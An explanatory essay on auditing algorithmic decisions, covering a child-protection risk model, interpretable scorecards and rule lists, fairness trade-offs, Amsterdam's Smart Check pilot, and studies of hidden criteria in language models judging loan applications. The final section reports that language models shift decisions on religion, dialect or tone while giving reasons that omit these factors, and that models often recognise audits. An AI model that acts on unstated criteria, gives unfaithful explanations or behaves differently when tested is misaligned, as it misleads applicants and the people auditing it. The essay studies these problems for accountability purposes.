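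Some auditors get better access than journalists but still can't publish their findings. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit that Eticas, an auditing organisation, completed in 2020 for a Latin American ministry. The institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report, and the paper summarises its findings without naming the country.

The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family. It uses 280 variables from seven administrative sources and covers 3.9 million children. Every month it produces lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, with alerts for the 5% of children at highest estimated risk. The developers tried five possible targets and chose entry into such a programme because the model could predict it best, although many children suffer serious harm without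 entering one.

The developers reported a high AUC of 0.94. At the threshold for alerts, the model identified 73% of the children who were later separated from their families. About 300 in every 100,000 children are separated. Among 100,000 children, the model would issue 5,000 alerts, covering about 219 of those 300 children and missing the other 81. More than 95% of alerts would therefore concern children who stay with their families, though some of them may need help too.

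The auditors compared existing groups of children and did not run a substitution test. Children with information about their mother on file were 2.2 times as likely to get a high-risk prediction as those without it. For information about the father, the ratio was 0.35. The model has 40 variables on mothers and 15 on fathers, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that it treats the mother's circumstances as the source of risk.

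That may be right, but the ratios alone can't prove it. Children with no father on record may also differ from other children in income, housing and other ways. The two ratios may also partly measure the same thing. The developers left children without parental information out of training and testing. If this means children with neither parent on file, every remaining child without a recorded father has a recorded mother, which would push the ratios in opposite directions. A substitution test could separate these explanations, but it would have to blank out all 40 variables on the mother together, and some of the altered records would then list neither parent.

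Comparing groups did reveal a disparity that a substitution test would have missed. Non-indigenous children were only 0.78 times as likely as indigenous children to get a high-risk prediction. The developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, so a tester has no such input to change. Other variables account for the difference, and leaving out indigenous status only made it harder to monitor.

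Children aged 16 and 17 were also missing from training and testing, but the model still scores them every month, along with children who have no parental information. These children are real examples of the strange cases that are a problem for a substitution test when they are only hypothetical, and the developers' accuracy figures don't cover them.

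## Models whose rules can be read directly

Reporters had to alter thousands of records to learn how Rotterdam's model treated women, because nobody can follow 500 trees at once. A builder can avoid that problem by limiting $F$, the class of functions that training searches, to functions short enough to print on a page.

### Points, rules and curves

A scorecard gives a person points for certain facts and adds them up. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, traces the idea back to at least a 1928 parole model, which gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". People chose those points by hand, but a computer can now choose them from data.

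The lender's postcode model is almost a scorecard already. Its builder could round the weight on postcode from 1.56 to 2 points, but an address in A would then multiply the odds of default by 7.4 instead of 4.75. Because rounding often costs accuracy in this way, an algorithm called RiskSLIM considers only whole numbers from the start:

$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_p\in\{-10,\dots,10\}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\left(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\right)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}1[b_j\neq 0]$$

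Here $x_{ij}$ is fact $j$ about person $i$, $b_j$ is the number of points for that fact, and $y_i$ is 1 if the predicted event happened and −1 if it didn't. (The printed formula leaves $y_i$ implicit.) The first part is the usual logistic loss. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every fact that gets any points, which keeps the card short. The search is hard because the points must be whole numbers, so the algorithm can't improve them by tiny steps. RiskSLIM replaces the curved loss with flat pieces that a standard solver can handle, adds more pieces where they approximate the curve poorly, and splits the remaining choices into branches. With a moderate number of facts, this takes a few minutes. One card it produced predicts arrest within three years of release from five items, each worth plus or minus one point.

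A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a person decides the case. The algorithm CORELS produced this list from the records of Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
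4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimises the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus a charge for length:

$$\min_{f\in F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}1[f(x_i)\neq y_i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, the list gains another rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but the algorithm can discard most of them without checking each one. Adding rules to the end of a list never changes the decisions made by earlier rules. So if the opening rules already have a higher combined penalty for mistakes and length than the best complete list found so far, no list that starts with them can be better. For the Broward data, CORELS found the best list and proved it optimal in under a minute.

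Anyone can work through the list by hand. It predicts arrest for a 23-year-old with two prior offences, but not for the same person at 24. It also predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. The printed list therefore uses sex, although Rudin describes it as using only age and past crimes and calls gender optional. A reader can notice this in a few seconds, whereas in Rotterdam it took an experiment.

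An explainable boosting machine (EBM) replaces points with curves:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)}f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, $f_j$ is a curve showing how much each value of input $j$ adds or subtracts, and $f_{jk}$ is a grid for one of a few selected pairs of inputs. At the start, every curve is flat. The training procedure fits a very small tree to the current errors using the first input alone, adds a small fraction of that tree to the first curve, moves on to the next input, and goes round all the inputs thousands of times. Because each tree uses one input, the software can add up all the trees for that input and keep only the total, which is the curve. It then picks the pairs that would most reduce the remaining errors and fits their grids in the same way.

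Before the first round of training on the lender's data, the model gives every borrower a risk of 12.5%. Borrowers with unstable work default 19.5 percentage points more often than that, and borrowers in postcode A 7.5 points more often, so both curves start to rise even though postcode has no effect of its own. Over later rounds, job stability accounts for more of the defaults and the postcode curve falls back towards zero. If training stops early, postcode keeps some of its weight. The curve shows exactly how the model uses postcode, but part of its height may only reflect when training stopped.

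The Dutch law article *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) calls the EBM a black box too, though less of one than Rotterdam's model, because complex statistics determine the score for each input. This seems too harsh on the finished model, since anyone can plot its curves, but the criticism is fair in one respect, because the plot doesn't show why a curve has its shape.

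### Why Rudin would stop explaining opaque models

Rudin wants organisations to use models with readable rules for high-stakes decisions, instead of training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated to follow or if a company keeps it secret.

She first argues that opaque models are often not significantly more accurate than readable ones on tables of meaningful facts, once the data is well prepared. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, which is easier with a model that people can read.

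She objects that explanations usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the person receiving the explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of those. Even perfect agreement would not be enough, because the imitation can reach the same answers from different facts.

Rudin thinks ProPublica mistook a model that imitates COMPAS for COMPAS itself. Besides comparing false positive rates, its reporters fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores with race as one of the inputs. Race mattered in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and they took this as a finding about COMPAS. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. A straight line can't follow a risk that drops steeply in a person's early twenties and then levels off, and if one racial group is younger than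 another, some of the effect of age can show up as an effect of race. Rudin proposes calling such imitations "summaries of predictions".

The point about ProPublica is good, but her claim that "Explanations must be wrong" is too sweeping, because it applies only to explanations that imitate the opaque model. A substitution test can show that this person's score would have been lower with one input changed, which is exactly true of the opaque model. The test can't describe the whole rule.

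Complex models also cause practical problems. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, 73% of forms will contain at least one error ($1-0.99^{130}$), compared with 3% for a rule that needs three facts. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current charge is, an omission that would be obvious in a printed rule. Judges are supposed to allow for the seriousness of the charge themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know they have to.

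### The replies

Companies have a financial reason to prefer opaque models, since few customers would pay for each use of a rule that fits on an index card. Rudin accepts that this is a major obstacle to adopting readable models and thinks only policy can overcome it. She suggests that organisations should not deploy an opaque model for certain decisions if a readable one performs as well. A weaker version would only require them to publish the accuracy of a readable alternative.

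Another objection is that people will game a rule they can read. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward the right behaviour, so that anyone who improves their credit score has also become a better borrower. This argument works for paying off debts, but it is less convincing for benefit fraud, where someone can lower their score by leaving an asset off the form, without changing anything the office cares about. The worry hardly arises for age or past convictions, because nobody can change them.

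Readable models also take more work to build. The search for a good model is harder, the builder needs to know the subject, and many organisations have no analysts trained for it. Rudin replies that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. That is probably true for a court system, but harder to accept for a small town with one data scientist.

*Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from Statistics Netherlands (CBS), reports Tessa Cramwinckel's finding that "explainable" mostly means that scientists can explain an algorithm to each other, while it remains a black box to the public. This criticism applies to a model with fifteen curves and a logarithm, but not to a four-line rule list.

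Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to tables with meaningful columns, and a bank's raw transaction history has no such columns until somebody makes them. Nubank's network gained 1.25% in AUC by using the transactions as well as the hand-made columns, a gain that a large bank may find worthwhile. Under Rudin's weaker proposal, the bank would at least have to state the size of that gain.

### Recidivism and home loans

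Rudin's main example is the Broward rule list. Its true and false positive rates on the county's data are similar to those of COMPAS, although it uses three facts and COMPAS uses more than 130. Rudin adds that standard methods and readable ones have performed about equally well across many definitions of reoffending and many types of crime. She cites two comparisons as evidence, one by her own group and one by the Dutch researchers Tollenaar and van der Heijden.

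COMPAS, however, is not typical of machine learning. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a long, secret questionnaire did no better than a rule using three facts, but leaves open whether the best opaque model would do better.

Equal accuracy also doesn't show that COMPAS is just an elaborate way of counting age and prior offences. Rudin, Wang and Coker reanalysed COMPAS, and by Rudin's account the score doesn't seem to depend heavily on criminal history. Two models can evidently be right equally often for different reasons, so a defendant can't reliably learn from the list why COMPAS scored them as it did.

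For credit, the evidence comes from a 2018 contest run by the scoring company FICO. FICO gave entrants data on home-equity loans and told them to build a black box that predicts default, then explain it. One team, which included Rudin, instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the opaque ones.

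Her own group produced both of the main examples, but Elhadri and colleagues, who were promoting an opaque model, report results that mostly agree. Logistic regression nearly matched XGBoost on loan applicants. It fell far behind on bank customers who might leave, but a single decision tree came close there, so it matters which readable model the builder tries. A tree can also be too large to read, as VIPER's were. When the data are tables of ordinary facts, a public body has little excuse for buying an opaque model without first testing several readable ones.

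A credit model can be long and still allow short explanations. Rudin describes one that refuses a loan if any one of many conditions holds, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts". The full list might contain hundreds of conditions, but a refused applicant needs only the one that applied to them, because it was enough for a refusal regardless of what else was in their file.

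### Equally accurate rules that disagree

Rudin has an explanation for why readable models so often keep up. Let $L(f)$ be the loss of model $f$ and $f^*$ the best model available. The Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, contains every model that is nearly as good:

$$R_\varepsilon=\{f\in F:\ L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

Data is finite, so many different models can perform within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. Rudin offers this as a reason to expect readable models to exist, not as a proof, and she says they may still be hard to find.

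The same fact is uncomfortable for the people being scored. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 past applications and knows whether each applicant moved house in the last year and whether they have applied before.

| Applicants | Number | Applications with a real error |
|---|---|---|
| Moved and applied before | 200 | 140 |
| Moved only | 100 | 50 |
| Applied before only | 100 | 50 |
| Neither | 600 | 30 |

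One rule flags everyone who moved, and another flags everyone who has applied before. Each flags 300 people, 190 of them correctly, so the two rules have the same flag rate, precision, true positive rate and false positive rate. Combining the facts doesn't help, because flagging people with both, or people with either, makes 190 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the same as each rule alone. A penalty for length would leave the two one-fact rules tied for first place.

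The two rules disagree about 200 people, half of whom made no error. Someone who has moved and never applied before will be investigated under one rule but not the other, and the office can't justify the difference from its data. An applicant who reads the printed rule learns which fact counted against them, but not that they would have avoided investigation under an equally good rule.

Rudin regards this freedom as an advantage because experts can choose whichever accurate model makes most sense to them, though she acknowledges that not all researchers agree. It is an advantage if the office chooses deliberately, but an office that takes whichever rule the software returns is choosing between the rules without knowing it. If recent movers are mostly migrants, for example, the office can choose the rule about earlier applications and investigate fewer migrants without losing any accuracy.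 It could also have staff read the 200 disputed files before anyone opens an investigation.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried a readable model on real applicants. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of those investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures reported in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the first reading. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

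The city, along with Leiden and others, had once used a Fraud Scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Because the scorecard's rules were readable, people could see what was wrong with them without an audit.

Smart Check was an EBM with 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. The Participation Council, a panel of benefit recipients and their advocates, was partly responsible for these choices. Its members could see the list of variables and objected to some, including year of birth. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the developers removed potentially discriminatory variables in response. The council still wanted the project stopped. It wrote in March 2022 that scoring everybody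 was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. An EBM adds up the values from its curves and converts the total to a score, and a score of 0.56 corresponds to a total of 0.24. A hypothetical applicant might start at 0, gain 0.30 for earlier benefits and 0.25 for the number of addresses, and lose 0.20 for assets. The total is 0.35 and the score 0.59, so the model flags the application. Without the 0.25 for addresses, the score would be 0.52 and the application would not be flagged, which a caseworker can see from the breakdown.

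The model learned the curves from about 3,400 past investigations. Each was labelled "worthy of investigation" or not based on caseworkers' judgments, and the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The sample also differed from the people the model would score, since more than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the city's welfare population.

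That mismatch matters for the threshold. Suppose the scores were accurate on training data with a base rate of 50%, and the real base rate was 7%. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 in the training data. Multiplying these by the real odds of the label, $0.07/0.93\approx0.075$, gives real odds of 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the threshold would have had to be about 0.94. This calculation assumes that the training data and the real cases differ only in how common the label is, which is surely too simple, but it suggests how far off 0.56 could have been.

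### The first test

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year and had staff reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

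That same month, the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warned that biases often arise because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check used neither, but the bias still appeared, so some of its 15 inputs must have differed between the groups.

The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. Those mistakes affected women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's pattern.

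Lighthouse Reports obtained the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship. The last two rows of the table follow from the others.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
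| Base rate | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Flagged, as a share of those worth investigating (true positive rate) | 59.2% | 44.4% |

The base rate of the "worthy" label was 59.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 47.0% for Dutch applicants. The others, 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants (17.68 ÷ 43.88) and 53.0% of Dutch applicants (13.70 ÷ 25.86), had nothing to investigate.

These base rates are far above 7%, so they describe the cases in the test rather than the city's applicants in general. Lighthouse Reports doesn't name the dataset behind the figures. The ratio of 17.68 to 13.70 matches the 30% gap in the May 2022 test, while the base rates look more like those of the training data.

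Which group the model treated worse depends on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be investigated than Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, but flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong.

### Which equalities can hold together

Four quantities for each group are enough to show why the measures conflict: the base rate $p$ (here the share of the group with the "worthy" label), the true positive rate $TPR$, the false positive rate $FPR$, and the precision $PPV$ (the share of flags that are correct).

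As shares of the whole group, correct flags make up $p\cdot TPR$ and wrong flags $(1-p)\cdot FPR$. Among flagged people, the ratio of wrong to correct is $(1-PPV)/PPV$. Therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)\,FPR}{p\,TPR}=\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\quad\Rightarrow\quad FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times TPR$$

For non-Dutch applicants, $1.48\times0.50\times0.592$ gives 0.439, as it should.

If two groups have different base rates, any two of $PPV$, $TPR$ and $FPR$ can be equal across the groups, but all three can be equal only if the model never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly. For such groups, flag rates, $TPR$ and $FPR$ can all be equal only if the model is no better than chance.

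The result also applies to COMPAS. In Broward County, 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. At those rates, any score with the same precision and the same true positive rate for both groups would have a false positive rate 1.95 times as high for black defendants, whether it came from COMPAS or from a four-line rule that replaced it.

Amsterdam chose to equalise a different measure, the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flags. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it thought that precision measured efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. That goal is reasonable, but the measure equals $(1-p)\cdot FPR$, where $p$ is the group's base rate. If base rates differ and anyone is wrongly flagged, equalising it makes false positive rates unequal, so the model fails another definition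 of fairness. For example, if 13.70% of each group were wrongly flagged, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

The identity doesn't imply Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing a gap in false positive rates will invariably widen the gap in precision, in flag rates or in both. Suppose the city left the results for Dutch applicants alone and withdrew 41% of the wrong flags and 55% of the correct flags against non-Dutch applicants. The false positive rate would be 25.9% and the precision 60.4% in both groups, and the gap in flag rates would shrink from 18 percentage points to 8. Only the gap in true positive rates would grow, because the model would flag 27% of the cases worth investigating among non-Dutch applicants and 44% among Dutch ones. Nobody would recommend this policy, since it withdraws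 more correct flags than wrong ones, but it shows that the city had more choices than simply swapping one unfairness for another.

These choices can matter legally. The Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) accepts fairness measures as part of the test for whether discrimination has occurred (*Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes*, 2026).

All the figures depend on caseworkers' labels, so rearranging the formula cannot show whether those labels are wrong. If caseworkers found fault with non-Dutch applicants too readily, the base rate of 59.7% is too high and some flags counted as correct were mistakes.

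### Reweighting

The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they could remove the bias, so they changed how much each training case counted. They gave applications that were worth investigating more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not. For applications with nothing to investigate, they did the reverse.

A standard formula for such weights is

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

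where $g$ is the group, $y$ the label and $P$ the share of training cases. Take two groups of equal size, and suppose 60% of non-Western and 45% of Western cases have the "worthy" label. The weights come to 0.88 and 1.19 for non-Western cases with and without the label, and 1.17 and 0.86 for Western ones. After weighting, the label covers 52.5% of both groups. Nationality no longer predicts the label, so training gains less from an input that mainly tells the groups apart.

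In testing, the reweighted model gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrong flags. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, according to the Pulitzer Center. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

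Other gaps had grown, including a substantial widening of the difference in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting made this worse. The city hadn't checked the results for parents at all. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing one trait didn't guarantee fairness for people with a combination of traits, such as women with a migration background. A researcher who had worked with the city on fair algorithms at CBS had concluded that formulas of this kind don't always work as intended, and that much depends on the quality of the original data.

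### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. An enforcement employee checked each flagged application before any investigation began, and another employee made the final decision on the benefit.

Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. It also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

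The city's account is more favourable. Openresearch.amsterdam says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim about performance is hard to assess because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, which left no caseworker results from the same months for comparison. The reporters' figures also have a weakness, since the reporters sent their code to the city, which ran it on the real records and returned only totals. When the city repeated parts of its analysis, it couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results.

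"Inconclusive" may be a fair word for some of the gaps. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one man in eight. A 22% gap between women and men would then arise by chance in about one pilot in nine, even if the model treated them alike. If the model wrongly flagged three men in ten, the same gap would arise by chance in only about one pilot in 200.

Nobody has explained the reversal. The excess of investigations is easier to understand, because a threshold chosen for training data full of "worthy" cases will flag too many people in a population where such cases are rare. Raising the threshold would have helped. But a lower base rate can't by itself explain the reversal. At the base rates in the first test, if the same share of flags had been wrong in both groups, non-Dutch applicants would have had a false positive rate about 1.3 times that of Dutch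 applicants. If real errors had then become rarer in both groups and nothing else had changed, the share of flags that were wrong should have become higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants, but it became lower. Perhaps the people who applied in 2023 differed from those of 2021, or the weights corrected for a pattern that held only in the older data.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. Some of the team had wanted another year to refine the model. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

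### What the city could see in advance

Because Amsterdam's model was readable, critics could object to specific parts of it. The Participation Council could argue about year of birth because it was on a list, and the developers could delete it knowing exactly what they had removed. Anyone with the model can also invent an applicant and see how many points each fact adds. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how readily the city handed over its code and documents. The city could do this partly because it was proud of them.

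None of this revealed the first model's bias. A curve for the number of addresses shows how having four addresses changes a score, but not who has four addresses. To learn that, the city needed a set of applicants whose nationality it knew, even though the model never used nationality. It also needed reinvestigations to find out which flags were mistakes, and a live pilot to find out that the pattern had changed. The city would have needed all three for an opaque model too.

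The curves also didn't show whether the labels were right. They reproduced whatever caseworkers treated as suspicious, and it is hard to tell from a plot whether a pattern reflects prejudice or fact. Meuwese and colleagues ask why the city didn't consider simpler models based on explicit rules. Such a model would have been easier to defend to an applicant, but it would have had the same problem if it had learned from the same 3,400 investigations.

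After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. The city had tested that process and found it biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but has postponed it several times.

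## Criteria that language models use and do not state

Amsterdam needed about 3,400 past investigations to train Smart Check, but a large language model can assess applications without any. An official pastes in an application, asks whether to approve it, and gets back a decision with a paragraph of reasons. Because the model was not trained on the office's files, the criteria it applies must come from other text it was trained on.

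### Where the criteria come from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of general text, which may include credit advice, news reports and court judgments. To do this well, it has to learn which facts go with which outcomes, whether or not those facts would count as reasons. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from criminal law. Higher courts tend to hear the more serious cases, so a model that has read many judgments may predict a longer sentence just because a higher court is hearing the case.

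Developers then tune the model to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found that this tuning greatly affected how Gemma 3, a Google model, judged mortgage applications. The version trained only to predict text approved everybody, probably because the letter A, which stood for approval, is so common in ordinary writing. The tuned version approved applicants with higher credit scores more often, although the researchers had given it no records of who repaid.

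The decision itself comes from the scores, called logits, that the model gives to each possible next token. If the only permitted answers are A for approve and B for deny, the model approves when the margin

$$M=\text{logit}_A-\text{logit}_B$$

is above zero, and its probability of approving is $1/(1+e^{-M})$, the same curve as in a logistic credit model. Every word of the application can move $M$, including the applicant's name and spelling.

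Asking the model to reason in writing first does not prevent this. Let $x$ be the application, $r$ the written reasoning and $y$ the decision. Then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)$$

A name in $x$ can act through the second factor, changing the decision while the reasoning stays the same. It can also act through the first, making the model more likely to write an unfavourable account of the same finances. A faithful explanation names the criteria the model used, but raters see only the text, so they can rate an unfaithful explanation just as highly.

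In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues gave an early demonstration that language models use dialect as an unstated criterion. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models produced fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt named their race, but negative judgments when only the dialect of a text implied it. The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. Those models are now old, but a similar pattern appears in later work. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models tested rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone than texts in standard American English, and their writers as less educated.

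### Searching for criteria nobody suspected

Hofmann and colleagues knew what they were looking for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search, so that nobody has to guess the criterion first. Their procedure is a substitution test with a filter for what the model mentions:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones. A language model reads three from each group and proposes concepts that might affect a decision, such as gender or tone. It does not see the tested model's answers.
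2. For each concept, a language model writes two versions of an application, one that makes the concept prominent and one that removes it. Another model throws out concepts whose rewrites also change something else, which eliminated 42% of the candidates.
3. The tested model decides the original applications and explains itself. If it cites a concept as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the concept is dropped from the search.
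4. The tested model decides both versions of each application, and a statistical test compares the results.
5. Where the two decisions differ, the procedure checks the reasoning again, and drops the concept if more than 30% of those cases cite it.

The comparison in step 4 is McNemar's test. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version with the concept, and $c$ the number in which it approves only the version without it. Pairs with matching decisions carry no information about the direction of an effect. If the concept makes no difference, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal, and

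$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

should be small. Testing many concepts would produce some positive results by luck, so a Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of concepts. With 100 concepts, each needs a p-value below 0.0005, which means a $\chi^2$ of about 12 instead of 3.8. The procedure works through the applications in growing batches and can stop early, but the bar is higher at first. With a quarter of the applications tested, $\chi^2$ has to be four times as large as at the end.

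Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only by a sentence about the applicant's religion. Neither answer gave religion as a reason. In the rejection, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was described as an insurmountable problem, while in the approval the same ratio was described as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness.

Across 2,500 such pairs, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, with a p-value of about one in a million. Together, these figures imply that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Some of the flips are probably noise, since the model answered each version only once. It cited religion in 12.4% of the answers where the decision flipped.

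The table shows the increase in loan approval rate, in percentage points, for the group or style in each column. A range covers several wordings of one concept. A dash means the search reported no effect that the model left unmentioned, sometimes because the model had mentioned the concept.

| Model | Women | Ethnic, racial or religious minorities | Proficient English | Formal tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
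| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1 | – | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | – | – | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7–2.8 | – | 2.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5–1.7 | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.1 | – | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 2.2 | 2.0–2.2 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 3.7–6.0 | – | – |

Every effect of gender, race or religion favours women or minorities, and Arcuschin and colleagues found the same in hiring and university admissions tasks. A lender who checked only for discrimination against women or minorities would have missed these effects. The effects of language may matter more in practice. A loan officer has little reason to care how formally someone writes, and proficiency in English can act as a proxy for national origin, much as proficiency in Dutch did in Rotterdam.

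Grok's nearly empty row in the table is partly misleading. Across the three tasks, the search flagged 30 concepts in the other six models. For Grok, 17 of these had no significant effect, but the search dropped another 10 because Grok mentioned them. Grok mentions demographic facts far more often than the other models do, and even a remark that ethnicity is "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting" can count as a mention. The search would therefore miss a criterion that a model names, calls irrelevant and uses anyway. Excluding mentioned criteria is sensible for a method that looks only for unmentioned ones, but readers can't use the table to rank the models by fairness.

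To test the procedure, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply certain biases, hiding some and stating others. The procedure found 85% of the biases the model was told to hide, identified the direction of each of these correctly, and filtered out all of those it was told to state. For biases that were not planted, only 67% of the reported effects across all three tasks have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, which is odd for findings that passed such a strict test. The loan applications were synthetic, and all seven models date from 2025.

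Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less. They sent 40,726 requests to five models in hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name, and none of their 36 planned comparisons survived correction for multiple testing. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. The two studies may still be compatible, because Vohra and Ravikiran had only about 2,700 requests for each model in each field, and an effect of two percentage points could easily go undetected. Arcuschin and colleagues also changed more than names, adding whole sentences about religion or language.

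Models nearly always recognised Vohra and Ravikiran's more transparent tests as audits. This is more awkward for both studies, because a model that recognises an audit may decide real applications differently.

### A mortgage model with even results

Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but write in a personal capacity, asked what equal results for black and white applicants prove. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one carried a name common among black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. They used 15 names of each kind and 20 credit score bands.

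The tuned Gemma 3 model, with 12 billion weights, approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with black-associated names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the black name in 10. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.83, and the margin $M$ showed no significant gap at any credit score, so the model passes by the usual standard.

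The researchers then looked inside it. A network like this processes text in layers, 48 in this case, and each layer passes on a list of numbers. At the position where the model is about to answer, they subtracted the numbers for the white name from those for the black name and averaged over all pairs:

$$\mu^l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(h^l_{i,B}-h^l_{i,W}\right)$$

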